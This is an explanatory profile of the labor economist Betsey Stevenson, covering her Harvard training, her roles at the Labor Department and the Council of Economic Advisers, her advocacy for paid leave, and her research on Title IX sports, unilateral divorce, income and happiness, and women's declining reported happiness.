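# Betsey Stevenson: her career in economics and government, and how she came to write about AI

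## Who is Betsey Stevenson, and what posts has she held?

Betsey Stevenson (born about 1971) is an American labor economist and a professor at the University of Michigan's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy. She has twice left university work to serve under President Barack Obama, first as chief economist of the Department of Labor (2010–2011) and then as a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, or CEA (2013–2015), the three-member White House body that advises the president on the economy. She has written dozens of papers and a college textbook with her partner, the economist Justin Wolfers. More recently, she has written essays on artificial intelligence.

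Those essays are why a reader interested in AI might want to know about the rest of her career. If machines take over much of the work people are now paid to do, people will need another source of income, and perhaps a substitute for whatever else their jobs gave them. Stevenson came to both problems after two decades of research on families, women's paid work and how happy people say they are in surveys.

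Labor economists study who takes a job, what it pays, and how laws, schools and families affect both. Their usual model divides a person's day into work and leisure. In *Studying How Work, Leisure and Home Influence Each Other*, an audio item for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Stevenson (2021) divided it into paid work, work at home, and leisure. Without the category of work at home, a model has to count cooking and childcare as leisure, so a mother who gives up her job to look after a baby appears to have chosen more leisure.

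### Training, and a first job outside the universities

Stevenson grew up in half a dozen states, the daughter of an Air Force pilot and a fine arts administrator, and finished high school in Virginia, according to *The Accessibility Economist*, Simison's (2024) profile of her in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Asked in the Mercatus Center's *Betsey Stevenson on Challenges in the U.S. Labor Market* how she got into economics, she joked that she was "born an economist". She took a degree in economics and mathematics at Wellesley College in Massachusetts in 1993, worked as a research assistant at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and completed her doctorate at Harvard in 2001.

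Her advisers there were Claudia Goldin, Lawrence Katz, and Caroline Hoxby. Goldin won the Nobel Prize in 2023 for her work on women in the American economy, Katz is a labor economist, and Hoxby works on the economics of education. Stevenson's dissertation was about Title IX, the 1972 provision against sex discrimination in federally funded education.

Goldin told Simison a story from those years as an example of Stevenson thinking like an economist. Stevenson would order several pairs of shoes at once from Zappos, then a new online shop, and have them delivered to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), near the Harvard campus. The delivery man had agreed to wait while she tried them on, and she might keep two pairs and hand back the rest. The NBER is a private, non-partisan organisation that circulates economists' research, mostly as working papers ahead of journal publication,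 and publishes conference volumes. Stevenson has been formally affiliated with it since 2008.

Between finishing her Harvard doctorate in 2001 and taking her first faculty post in 2004, Stevenson worked at Forrester Research, a firm that sells companies research about technology. Online biographies tend to mention the job without a source, but *Lawrence Katz's Ph.D. Students* (2026) confirms it, listing Forrester as her initial placement. Katz keeps this record of the people whose dissertations he supervised or for whom he wrote job-market letters. It includes first employers but not dates, so it doesn't show how long she stayed. Jed Kolko, who finished a year before her and later became a senior official at the Commerce Department, also started at Forrester, so the choice wasn't unheard of for a Harvard labor economist at the time. Wolfers took the more usual path and started at Stanford's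 business school.

Stevenson's work at Forrester has no connection to her later essays about AI. She spent the following years researching marriage, divorce, school sports and happiness.

### From Wharton to Michigan

In 2004 Stevenson became an assistant professor of business and public policy at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Between 2005 and 2009 she was also a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and San Francisco. She left for the Labor Department in September 2010, stayed there a year, and spent the following academic year as a visitor in the economics department at Princeton.

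Stevenson then moved to the University of Michigan, where she is still a professor. She joined its Ford School in September 2012 as an associate professor with tenure, took leave from July 2013 to August 2015 to serve on the CEA, and became a full professor in September 2019. These dates come from the ride-hailing company Lyft's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting that must describe each director's career. Her official Ford School profile, *Betsey Stevenson*, lists her as professor of public policy and as professor of economics "by courtesy", meaning that she has a title in the economics department but her regular post is in the policy school.

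In November 2020, Stevenson joined the Biden-Harris transition team for the Treasury as a volunteer.

Moving back and forth like this is less unusual than outsiders may think. Of the 257 people on Katz's list, five besides Stevenson served on the CEA, two of them as chair, and two more had been chief economist at the Labor Department. Stevenson trained among economists who saw a few years in Washington as a normal part of a career and assumed that research on wages and families should be of some use to a president.

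### Columns, a textbook and a podcast

She started writing for people outside economics well before she worked in government. In an early example, *Marriage and the Market* (2008), she and Wolfers wrote for Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They observed that only 41% of married couples had their own children at home, against 75% in 1880, and asked what marriage was for if it was no longer mainly for raising children. They argued that the family had moved from shared production to shared consumption. In their account, couples once married to share the work of running a household, and now marry because they enjoy things like films, hobbies or church more together. Economists call this a consumption complementarity, meaning that one person enjoys a thing more when the other has it too. The essay introduces the term only after explaining the idea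 in ordinary words ("love and companionship"), and Stevenson has written for the public in much the same way ever since.

Stevenson has written columns for Bloomberg, the financial news company, in at least two periods, though her biographies don't give the years. The Hamilton Project's *Betsey Stevenson*, an undated note from a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, lists her as a columnist for Bloomberg View, as the company's opinion pages were then called, a visitor at the University of Sydney, and a member of the American Economic Association's executive committee. EEOC's *Betsey Stevenson Professor of Public Policy and Economics, University of Michigan* (2019), her biography for a hearing at the federal agency that polices job discrimination, lists the same visiting and committee posts, so the two texts probably date from about the same time. Macmillan Learning's *About the Authors*,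 written for the first edition of her textbook in 2020, describes her more loosely as an "occasional editorialist". She was writing columns for Bloomberg when Simison profiled her in early 2024, and still was in January 2025. It is unclear whether she stopped in between.

In January 2025, Stevenson wrote a column titled "Watch What Consumers Do, Not How They Feel". According to the summary on the Ford School's *Betsey Stevenson* news page, she questioned whether consumer sentiment has much to do with how the economy performs, and wanted attention to go to what consumers are able to do. Pollsters measure sentiment by asking households how they rate their own finances and the state of the economy. She was writing during a dispute about the economy that President Biden was about to hand over. Two weeks earlier, when the radio programme *Marketplace* asked for her word of the year, she had called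 the American economy in 2024 "tragically underrated", pointing to labor force participation and wages after inflation.

Stevenson makes a different argument in the columns that Simison describes, which were about how to make the economy fairer. She starts from the premise that people "feel that the economy is rigged against them" and that this feeling causes much political anger. Policy, she argues, should therefore aim for an economy that feels fairer as well as one that grows. She thought the idea might become a book and planned to work on it during a sabbatical in Australia in 2024. She had already had a chance to use it in 2023, when the Obama Foundation asked her to lead a group of outside advisers on the economic part of a speech by Obama. He went on to call for stronger labor laws, a larger safety net and fairer taxation of corporations and the wealthy.

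Stevenson's two arguments are in slight tension, because in one she tells readers to discount how people feel about the economy, while in the other she treats those feelings as the problem to solve. I think most economists would say the two can be reconciled by asking what the feelings are supposed to be evidence of.

A household's pessimism is weak evidence about output or employment, which statisticians measure directly, but much better evidence about whether that household will tolerate current conditions. Pessimism is harder to reconcile with the statistics when a survey asks people about their own finances, because they know more about those than any statistician does.

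Stevenson and Wolfers published an introductory textbook, *Principles of Economics*, with Macmillan in 2020, and it is the work most likely to outlast the columns. A second edition followed in 2023, and by March 2024 they were working on a third. Separate volumes cover microeconomics (the choices of people and firms) and macroeconomics (the economy as a whole), and publishers in many countries have translated or adapted the books. Students now mostly subscribe to the text, along with podcasts and interactive tools, instead of buying a printed copy.

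Few students in introductory economics courses will become economists, though the courses have often been taught as if all of them would. Stevenson and Wolfers write in their foreword that "every single one of them is an economic decision maker", so their examples are decisions a student might face, such as whether to buy a car or use rideshare, or whether graduate school is worth it. To weigh the costs and benefits of graduate school, a student has to add the fees to the wages lost while studying, which beginners tend to forget, and compare the total with the extra pay the degree may bring over the following years. The student learns what economists mean by opportunity cost, the value of the best thing one gives up, by working through a question of personal interest.

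Simison's evidence that this works is mostly testimony. Alicia Modestino, an economist at Northeastern University who uses the book in a master's course, told him that "the students love it" and that earlier texts were hard to read and out of date on policy. She is well placed to judge, but she also finished her Harvard doctorate in the same year as Stevenson and Wolfers, and her name appears just above Stevenson's on Katz's list. A comparison of what students learn from this book and from competing books would be stronger evidence.

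Stevenson and Wolfers brought the same approach to people who will never take the course through their podcast, *Think Like an Economist*. They made more than 50 episodes in 2020–21, each explaining an economic idea in everyday terms, on the principle that every decision is an economic decision.

She also appears regularly in the news. The Ford School listed eight appearances in the first eighteen days of March 2025, six of them about tariffs, on outlets including *Meet the Press* and Australian television. She and Benny Docter publish a monthly analysis of the official employment figures. In July 2017 she testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee, after the Labor Department had reported six million unfilled jobs (Ford School, *Stevenson testifies at Congressional hearing on record-breaking job vacancies*, 2017).

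Much of this commentary stays close to her research. In an interview that WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Florida, carried in August, she said that changes in flexible work affect women more than men because women were already more likely to seek such arrangements before the pandemic. She first said that working from home had pushed college-educated women with young children into the labor force, then corrected herself, saying it was more that it had kept them in. The distinction matters for policy because keeping a mother in her job is a different task from finding her a new one. Interviewers have lately begun asking her about AI too. When Kotlikoff had her on his economics podcast that September, in *Betsy Stevenson, Former Department of Labor Chief Economist* (2026), AI and the labor market came first among the advertised topics, ahead of the federal budget, divorce and sports.

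### Affiliations in 2026

Besides her chair at Michigan, Stevenson is a research associate of the NBER, and the Ford School lists fellowships at the Centre for Economic Policy Research in London and the Ifo Institute in Munich. She is an elected member of the National Academy of Social Insurance and sits on the research advisory board of the Committee for Economic Development, an American business-led policy group. Her 2019 biography also listed the Sydney post and the seat on the American Economic Association's executive committee, but her Michigan profile no longer does.

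Stevenson is a director of one listed company, Lyft. She joined the board in November 2023, and her current term runs to 2028. She serves on the audit committee and the nominations and corporate governance committee. Lyft says it chose her for her research on work and families, which it expects to help the company "respond to an evolving workforce". The board counts her as independent under stock exchange rules, meaning that it found no relationship likely to interfere with her judgment as a director. She could still have a stake in policy towards technology companies. The proposals in her essays on AI include a tax on data use and on the profits of digital firms, which could well fall on Lyft.

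## What did she do in government?

### Chief economist at the Labor Department

The Labor Department's chief economist advises the secretary of labor on how policies are likely to affect jobs and pay. Stevenson held the post for a year from September 2010, under Hilda Solis. Her work covered unemployment insurance, job creation, training, the minimum wage and retirement security, according to Wharton Magazine's *At the Center of the Storm*, an interview from her second month in the job. She was also the secretary's deputy to the White House economic team, according to the Ford School, so she worked with the president's economic staff almost three years before joining it.

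The recession had ended more than a year earlier, but unemployment was still near 10%, and economists disagreed about why. Some thought much of it had become structural, meaning that employers had jobs to offer but the unemployed lacked the skills to fill them. They pointed out that vacancies were rising while unemployment wasn't falling. If they were right, the government ought to concentrate on retraining people. But if the problem was weak demand, training would do little until demand picked up, and job creation and unemployment benefits mattered more.

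Stevenson thought there were too few jobs. If skills were the problem, she argued, recruiters would keep calling the few workers who had the right ones to offer them more money, and she could find no occupation where that was happening. She thought the rise in vacancies was temporary and common early in recoveries, perhaps because employers with many applicants take longer to choose. Her own department put effort into training, so it was candid of her to say in public that a lack of it was "not the fundamental problem". The fall in unemployment to below 4% before the pandemic supports her view, since it would have been difficult if the workers of 2010 had been as badly matched to the available jobs as the structural account implied.

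More than a decade later, Stevenson and Weinryb Grohsgal (2022) discussed this period in *Oral history interview with Betsey Stevenson*, for Columbia University's archive of the Obama presidency. They covered the causes of long-term unemployment, the expansion of unemployment insurance, and how job losses differed between goods-producing and service industries. It is harder to establish which decisions she changed, as is usually the case with advisers.

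### The Council of Economic Advisers

In June 2013, Obama announced Stevenson's appointment to the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), according to Wellesley College's *Betsey Stevenson '93 Has Been Appointed to President Obama's Council* (2013). Congress created the CEA in 1946 to give the president objective economic analysis and advice. The president chooses its three members, but only the chair needs the Senate's approval. Stevenson took her oath on August 6, two days after Jason Furman took his as chairman. She succeeded Katharine Abraham, who had left in April. Stevenson was responsible for social policy, the labor market and trade, according to the Hamilton Project.

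Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, compares the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which he ran, to an in-house think tank. It had about 35 staff, few of them permanent government employees. About ten were senior economists, often professors on leave, and another ten or so were junior staff who were working on a doctorate or planning to start one. The White House also has a National Economic Council, which is easy to confuse with the CEA. Its staff manage the policy process and help to get laws passed, while the CEA's staff mostly analyse and write.

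Much of what the council wrote was for readers inside the White House. The Council of Economic Advisers (2016) reported that in 2015 it wrote a daily briefing memo for the president, the vice president and senior staff, and further memos almost every day on new statistics. Twice a year it started work on the forecast used in the president's budget, and it produced that forecast with the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget. It also advised on enforcing existing trade agreements and on future trade policy.

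The council's main public work is the *Economic Report of the President*, a book-length report it writes each year. The council calls the report an important vehicle for presenting the administration's policies, which is somewhat at odds with the council's duty to be objective. Economists can be careful about every number in such a report and still favor the numbers that help a bill the president wants.

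Furman, Stevenson and Maurice Obstfeld, by then the council's third economist, all signed the letter that came with the 2015 report (Council of Economic Advisers, 2015), so its findings are not hers alone. Her brief did include work on families, though, and the dates strengthen the case that she influenced the council's June 2014 report on working families. James Stock had left in May and his successor, Obstfeld, did not arrive until late July, so Stevenson was the only member serving alongside the chairman when that report was published.

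### Reports on families and young children

In 2014 the Council of Economic Advisers published *Nine Facts About American Families and Work*, which the White House promoted ahead of its first Summit on Working Families. The council argued that workplaces had not kept up with changes in families. More than 40% of mothers were the sole or main earner in their household. In 2008, 60% of fathers in two-earner couples reported conflict between work and family, up from 35% in 1977. Only half of workers earning under $540 a week had any paid leave, compared with more than 80% of those earning over $1,230. Between 1990 and 2012, the United States fell from 7th to 16th among 24 developed countries in women's labor force participation, and the council thought the country's weak leave policies had contributed.

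It also estimated that without the gains women had made since 1970, the median family's income would be $13,000 lower. Eight months later, *The Economics of Family-Friendly Workplace Policies* (2015), the Council of Economic Advisers' chapter in that year's *Economic Report*, put the loss at about $9,000. To reach the lower figure, the council's economists took the families of 2013, gave extra weight to those in which women worked few hours until the pattern of women's hours matched that of 1970, and then calculated the reweighted median income. The actual median had risen by nearly $11,000 since 1970, so by this estimate women's extra work accounted for most of the increase.

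The council explained the $13,000 estimate much less fully. In one place it attributed the figure to women's gains in general, including their earnings, and in another to participation alone, so the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. The reweighting behind both also leaves out the possibility that men would have worked longer hours or earned higher wages if women had stayed at home.

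Much of the 2015 chapter is an attempt to show that leave and flexible hours can pay for themselves. Its best evidence comes from a large public utility that let workers in one unit choose their hours for a year. Absences in that unit fell by more than 20% and went back up when the trial ended, while absences in the other units stayed about the same. This is fairly convincing evidence for flexible hours, at least at one company.

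The evidence on sick leave is weaker. To support the claim that paid sick days do not lower profits, the council cited a survey in which about 90% of 253 California employers reported no harm to profitability. But the survey concerned California's family leave program, which gave workers six weeks of leave funded by a payroll tax. Employers pay for sick days themselves, so sick days could reduce profits more. San Francisco's 2007 sick leave law is more relevant. Employment and the number of businesses there grew relative to surrounding areas without such a law, though other factors may have contributed.

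In December 2014 the Council of Economic Advisers released *The Economics of Early Childhood Investments* on the day of a White House summit on early education. HuffPost noted that Obama had not persuaded Congress to pass a major preschool bill. The council argued for spending early in a child's life because the benefits have longer to accumulate, young brains are more adaptable, and skills learned before kindergarten may make later ones easier to learn. It also argued that affordable care lets parents work more and that the extra income helps the child.

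The headline figure was a return to society of $8.60 for every dollar spent, about half of it from the children's higher earnings as adults. The council was careless with this number. It wrote in its introduction that past programmes had returned "up to" $8.60, but in its summary that expanding early learning would return "roughly" that much. That forecast is optimistic because it assumes a new national programme would match the best result from older ones.

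The council's narrower estimates are easier to defend. It estimated that early education raised adult earnings by 1.3% to 3.5%, and that recent state programmes yielded $9,166 to $30,851 in extra career income per child after costs. If all families enrolled their children at the rate of high-income families, the net gain from earnings alone would be $4.8 billion to $16.1 billion for each year's group of children. Preschool could be a good investment even if it returned well under $8.60 per dollar spent.

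### Paid leave, from argument to executive order

In September 2014, Stevenson argued for these policies in her own name in *An Obama Economist Explains How to Help Working Moms*, an interview with Cohn for the New Republic. She said that a mother without paid leave may have to quit her job to get the time she wants with a newborn, and then has no easy way back. Such a mother in 2014 was also likely to have more education and experience than one in 1970, so the economy lost more when she left.

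Cohn objected that a parent at home is doing something valuable too. Stevenson agreed, and said she wanted people to make the choice that was right for them, rather than one forced on them by a lack of support. He then asked why the government shouldn't wait for other companies to follow Google, which had improved its retention of new mothers by lengthening leave from three months to five. She said a business school professor had told her the market would probably solve the problem by itself in 30 to 40 years, which she thought was a long time to wait.

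In January 2015, Obama began pushing for workers to earn up to seven days of paid sick leave a year. He also told federal agencies to let staff with a new child or a sick relative take six weeks of sick leave before they had earned it. Stevenson defended the plans, telling the *New York Times* that paid-leave programmes had helped workers in several states, according to the Ford School's *Stevenson cited in coverage of Obama’s push for paid sick leave* (2015).

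The White House (2015) cited a council estimate that Connecticut's sick leave law had raised the share of workers there with sick leave to 78%, compared with an average of 63% across New England. Some of that gap probably had other causes, because the council said the law covered only 12% to 24% of the state's workers, and many of those may have had sick leave already.

Congress passed no general law on paid sick leave, but on September 7, 2015, a month after Stevenson had left the council, Obama signed an order covering companies that work for the federal government. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama's Labor Day executive order* (2015) reported that their employees would earn an hour of leave for every 30 hours worked, up to seven days a year, and that the administration expected 300,000 people to gain sick leave they had not had before. *Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Provide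 Paid Sick Leave*, by the employment lawyers Kaczmarek, Schuman and Jackson, pointed out that the terms closely followed the Healthy Families Act, a bill that had stalled in Congress.

A president can set conditions for companies that sell to the government but cannot require every employer to provide sick leave, so Obama justified the order as a way to promote "economy and efficiency in procurement" (Federal Register, *Establishing Paid Sick Leave for Federal Contractors*, 2015). About 39% of private-sector employees, or tens of millions of people, had no paid sick leave at the time, and the order reached only a small part of this group.

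Simison credits Stevenson's work on leave with influencing the order, and her oral history lists sick leave for federal employees and contractors among the issues she worked on. Her work seems to have helped lead to the order, though many people contributed to it and she had left by the time Obama signed it. She was back at Michigan that autumn, teaching a course called "Social Policy Making Through the Executive Branch", according to the Ford School's *In the news, Stevenson talks My Brother's Keeper, min. wage, job licensing*.

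### What sick leave costs

Stevenson told Simison that paid sick leave raises employers' costs by only 2% and raises productivity because fewer people work while ill and infect their colleagues. Simison gives no calculation behind the 2%, but the figure is plausible. Seven eight-hour days are 56 hours, or 2.7% of a full-time working year of 2,080 hours. An employee who takes five of the seven days costs the employer about 1.9% in wages. The cost would be lower for firms that already offer sick leave and higher for those that must hire a substitute.

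The 2015 chapter cites a study of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as evidence of the productivity gain. After the pandemic peaked, absences fell faster among public employees, most of whom had paid sick leave, than among private employees. This is consistent with sick leave slowing the spread of flu, but public and private workers differ in many other ways.

Employers were more worried about the cost. In August 2017, Wilson, writing for the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, complained that contractors could not count the leave towards the hourly benefits that another law already required. The Labor Department had just lowered the benefit requirement for some contracts to offset part of the expense. Wilson also noted that President Trump had kept the order while reversing many of Obama's others.

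The Cato Institute objects more broadly that private employers have greatly expanded paid leave over the past 50 years without a government programme, and that policymakers would do better to remove barriers to flexible work. It was writing about parental leave, but its argument also applies to sick leave. The council's figures partly counter this argument, because the leave that employers offered voluntarily went disproportionately to better-paid workers.

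The council's own chapter raises a harder problem for Stevenson's side. Its economists described paid leave as a form of compensation, like wages or health insurance. If so, employers who have to provide it may recover some of the cost through smaller pay rises, leaving low-paid workers who would rather have the money worse off. A 2% cost, though small for an employer, could matter to someone on a low wage.

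### The Biden transition and the Obama Foundation

Stevenson's later work for Democratic politicians has been brief and advisory. Before Biden took office, his transition teams reviewed federal departments, and she served on the team for the Treasury, which handles taxes and federal borrowing. She did not take a post in his administration.

Her work on Obama's 2023 speech at the Obama Foundation's Democracy Forum drew more on her skill at explaining economics. Valerie Jarrett, a former senior adviser in Obama's White House who by then ran the foundation, told Simison that Stevenson could break down complex policies and "explain the impact on people". In 2024 Stevenson still hoped to revive the national debate about a universal paid leave policy.

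## What did her research find about work, family and happiness?

Stevenson did the research she is best known for before she joined the CEA in 2013. Economists can rarely run experiments on schools or marriages, so in some of her early papers she looked for laws that had affected some states more than others and compared what happened afterward. She and Wolfers also studied surveys of how happy people say they are. They had no such law to use in that work, and their findings are harder to interpret.

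### School sports and women's careers

In an American survey that began in 1979, women who had played high school sports had about a year more schooling than other women and earned about 14% more. But confident, energetic girls may be more likely both to join a team and to do well at work, so sport may not have caused these gaps. When Stevenson (2006) allowed for family background, schools, test scores and self-esteem in *Beyond the Classroom*, the gaps shrank to about 0.4 of a year and 7%. She could not rule out that the remaining gaps also came from differences in who chose to play.

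To isolate the effect of playing sports, she needed girls who played because they had been given the chance. Title IX, the 1972 law she studied in her dissertation, gave many girls that chance. To comply, schools had to bring girls' participation in sports close to boys'. One girl in 27 played in 1972 and one in four by 1978, while boys stayed at about one in two. But the law applied to the whole country at once, so a simple comparison of women before and after it would also pick up everything else that changed for women in those years.

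Stevenson's solution was to look at boys' participation in high school sports. Before Title IX, few girls played in any state, but boys' participation varied a lot between states, largely because small high schools put a bigger share of their students on teams. To comply with the law, states with more boys on teams had to add more places for girls.

She first checked that states had behaved this way. In states where boys' participation in 1971 was 10 percentage points higher, girls' participation rose by an extra 3 to 4 points by 1978. The same comparison for the 1980s showed no link, which suggests that the law was responsible. She then used census data to compare women aged 25 to 34 in 1980, who had been at high school before the law took effect, with women of the same age in 2000, who had been there after it. She tested whether schooling and employment had risen more in the states that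 had to add the most girls. Economists call the boys' rate an instrument, meaning a variable that changes the thing under study (here girls' sport) and, they hope, affects the outcome in no other way.

Stevenson (2010) estimated that a 10-percentage-point rise in a state's female sports participation raised women's college attendance by 1 point and their labor force participation by 1 to 2 points. Girls' participation had risen by about 30 points nationally, which by her estimate would have led about three more women in every hundred to attend college. More women also entered occupations that had been mostly male. She could draw no conclusion about wages because the estimates were unstable and sometimes negative. One possible reason is that the extra women looking for work held wages down.

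The census doesn't record who played, so these estimates are for whole states, not individual athletes. In one of them, a 10-point rise in girls' participation increased the share of women with jobs by 1.9 points. If the whole effect fell on the additional players, sport raised each one's chance of having a job by 19 percentage points, which seems like a large effect for a few seasons of sport. States where more boys played may also have changed in other ways that helped women. Stevenson checked and found that, before the law, boys' participation had no relationship with girls' course choices or women's employment. This is some reassurance that the states didn't already differ in these ways, but weaker evidence that they would have changed similarly without the law.

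In a 2007 study, Stevenson also found that white students with married, wealthy and educated parents were more likely to play sports, so girls from better-off families got a disproportionate share of any benefits Title IX brought through sports.

### Divorce without consent

In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. Many states passed similar laws over the next two decades, and critics later blamed these unilateral divorce laws for the decline of the American family. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), Stevenson and Wolfers studied people in violent marriages, who might have had the most to gain from the laws.

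Under the older rules, a woman who wanted to divorce a violent husband had to prove fault in court or persuade him to agree. If she left without a divorce, she couldn't remarry or take a share of the couple's assets. The new laws let her divorce him without doing either. Some women would now leave, and others might stay and be treated better because their husbands knew they could leave.

Economic theory did not clearly predict either effect. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain at no cost will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right, so a couple would split up only if they were jointly better off apart, whatever the law. But that assumption about bargaining is a poor fit for a household where one person hits the other. Some models of marriage also imply that divorce law doesn't affect how couples treat each other, because spouses bargain by threatening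 things like silence or a night on the couch, which the law doesn't change.

Stevenson and Wolfers compared 36 states and Washington, DC, which adopted unilateral divorce at different times, with 14 states that already had it or had not adopted it. They counted suicides using death certificates from 1964 to 1996. After allowing for economic conditions, welfare policy and population, they estimated that the female suicide rate was 8.3% lower on average over the twenty years following a reform, and 16.4% lower from the nineteenth year on. The average rate was 54 suicides a year per million women, so an 8.3% fall means four or five fewer deaths per million women each year. They found no discernible effect on male suicide.

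The timing supports their interpretation, since female suicide did not start falling before the laws changed. Women aged 25 to 65 accounted for most of the decline, and there was no change among teenagers. However, when each state is allowed its own long-run trend, the estimate becomes slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

For domestic violence, they had only two national surveys of couples, from 1976 and 1985. The share of wives whose husbands had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. Subtracting one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences, gave an estimated reduction of 4.3 points after rounding, or about a third of the usual rate. More than half of this comes from the rise in the other states, so the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that violence would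 have risen similarly in the reforming states without the reforms. Another weakness is that 31 states had already changed their laws by the first survey.

The evidence on murder is weaker still. Using FBI records for 1968 to 1994, Stevenson and Wolfers found that murders of women by their partners fell by about 10%. But the decline may have begun before the reforms, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared it with the trend in other murders. They called the timing "somewhat worrying" and left readers to judge how much it weakened the result.

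If the laws did save lives, extra divorces were probably not the main reason. Wolfers had found in separate work that the divorce rate rose only a little after the reforms and that the rise faded within a decade. But the fall in female suicide kept growing for fifteen years or more. Stevenson and Wolfers thought that abused spouses had gained bargaining power inside their marriages, and that people who married under the new laws may have made better matches. They couldn't measure the two effects separately.

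### Income and happiness

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people in a country report more happiness than poorer people, but that a country doesn't seem to become happier as its economy grows. The usual explanation for this Easterlin paradox is that people judge their income against their neighbors', so nobody moves ahead when everyone gets richer.

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox with surveys from more countries and several decades. People in richer countries reported higher well-being on average, and the relationship with income was about as strong between countries as between people within one country. Economic growth was also associated with rising happiness over time. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparisons with other people matter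 less than Easterlin's followers supposed.

Easterlin still disagreed. According to Stevenson and Wolfers's 2013 paper, *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, he and Onnicha Sawangfa argued in 2009 that rising national income does not go with rising happiness at any level of income. The two sides disagree mainly about whether differences between countries can be used to predict what will happen as one country grows. Rich countries may be happier partly because of things like good government, which growth doesn't automatically bring. The 2013 paper can't settle this, because it compares countries and people with one another and not with their own past. Stevenson and Wolfers rely on their 2008 results and later work with Daniel Sacks for evidence of changes over time, and they acknowledge that comparable surveys over long periods are hard to put together.

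Their main target in 2013 was a more moderate claim, that money raises happiness only until people have met their basic needs. Economists had put the threshold anywhere from $8,000 to $25,000 a year. Stevenson and Wolfers used the Gallup World Poll, which asked people in 155 countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and found that this relation fitted well:

W = a + b ln(Y)

In the equation W = a + b ln(Y), W is well-being, Y is income, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. A given percentage increase in income therefore adds the same amount to well-being at any income level. An extra 10% adds about 0.095b for both a poor person and a rich one, although 10% is far more dollars for the rich person. Across countries, b was 0.33 for the ladder question and 0.44 for a question about life satisfaction, measured in standard deviations (the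 typical spread of answers within a country). A country with twice the income of another would therefore be about 0.23 standard deviations higher on the ladder.

If there were a threshold, the slope b would fall towards zero above it. On the ladder question, the slope was steeper for rich countries, at 0.67 among those with more than $15,000 per person and 0.25 among those with less. Smaller surveys gave less precise answers but no good evidence of a threshold. Within countries, the slope was steeper above a household income of $15,000 than below it in 61 of 98 cases. Stevenson and Wolfers also cite an American poll in which everyone with an income over $500,000 was "very happy", but only eight people were in that group.

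They were studying how people rate their lives, not how they feel from day to day. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found in 2010 that Americans earning over $75,000 had no better daily moods than those earning just below that, though their ratings of their lives kept rising with income.

The logarithmic relation also implies that transferring money from a richer person to a poorer one can raise their combined well-being. Suppose a government takes $2,000 from someone with $200,000 and gives it to someone with $20,000. The recipient's income rises by 10%, which raises their well-being by b ln(1.10), or about 0.095b. The other person's income falls by 1%, which changes their well-being by b ln(0.99), or about −0.010b. Their combined well-being therefore rises by about 0.085b, or roughly 0.03 standard deviations if b is 0.33. The total gain is small, but the recipient gains more than nine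 times as much well-being as the other person loses.

This calculation assumes that income causes the difference in well-being. If people earn more because they are cheerful or healthy, giving someone money will raise their well-being less than the slope implies. The calculation also assumes that b is the same for both people, but this matters less. The richer person's b would have to be more than nine times the other's to cancel the gain, and on the ladder question b differed less than threefold between rich and poor countries.

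The calculation also assumes that the transfer changes nobody's behavior. In practice, both the tax and the payment may discourage work. The sum of W would still rise if only $250 of the $2,000 reached the recipient, but a tax that made many people work less could cost more than the money it moved. Finally, adding up W treats a step on the ladder as the same amount of well-being for everyone. Stevenson and Wolfers warned that any conclusion about diminishing gains depends on how researchers turn survey answers into numbers.

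### The decline in women's reported happiness

American women gained better pay, more education and more control over their lives after 1970, but "The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness" (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2009) showed that they reported being less happy. The main data came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1972 whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Women were 4 percentage points more likely than men to answer "very happy" in 1972, but 1 point less likely by 2006. Men's answers hardly changed over that period.

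Women's happiness fell by about 0.13 standard deviations relative to men's. The median woman in 1972 was as happy as a man at the 53rd percentile of men that year, and the median woman in 2006 would have been at about the 49th. National averages of happiness move slowly, so this is a larger change than it may sound. Stevenson and Wolfers calculated that unemployment would have to rise by about 8.5 percentage points to lower happiness by as much. Based on the logarithmic relation between income and happiness, the decline is equivalent to losing about 27% of national income.

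These figures fit poorly with their position in the Easterlin dispute. American income per person nearly doubled over the period, which by their own estimates should have raised average happiness by around a quarter of a standard deviation. Instead, women's happiness fell and men's didn't rise. This may be partly because the growth went mostly to the better-off, since incomes in the bottom half grew by less than 0.5% a year.

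Happiness fell about as much among women without jobs as among those with them, and mothers did not fare clearly worse than childless women. These findings count against the best-known explanation for the decline in women's happiness, that women took paid jobs and still did most of the housework. Studies of time use also show that total working hours fell about equally for both sexes. Single parenthood doesn't explain the decline any better, because single and married parents had similar trends. Fading excitement about the women's movement doesn't explain it either, because women too young to have taken part showed a similar decline. Black women were an exception and became happier, as did black men.

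One weakness of all these comparisons is that the sorts of women who were married, employed or college-educated changed between 1972 and 2006. A change in who belongs to a group can hide a change in how its members feel.

Stevenson and Wolfers couldn't choose between several possible explanations. Women may have begun comparing themselves with men as well as with other women, or their expectations may have risen faster than their opportunities. They may also have been trying to succeed at more things at once. Female high school seniors came to attach more importance to 13 of 14 areas of life, including work, friendship and community leadership. The exception was "finding purpose and meaning in my life".

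Women may also have changed how they answered questions about happiness without their lives getting worse. Women in the 1970s may have felt obliged to say they were happy, and later generations may have been more candid or set a higher standard. Suicide among women fell over much of the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in well-being. But suicide reflects the most desperate cases, so it is weak evidence about the average woman.

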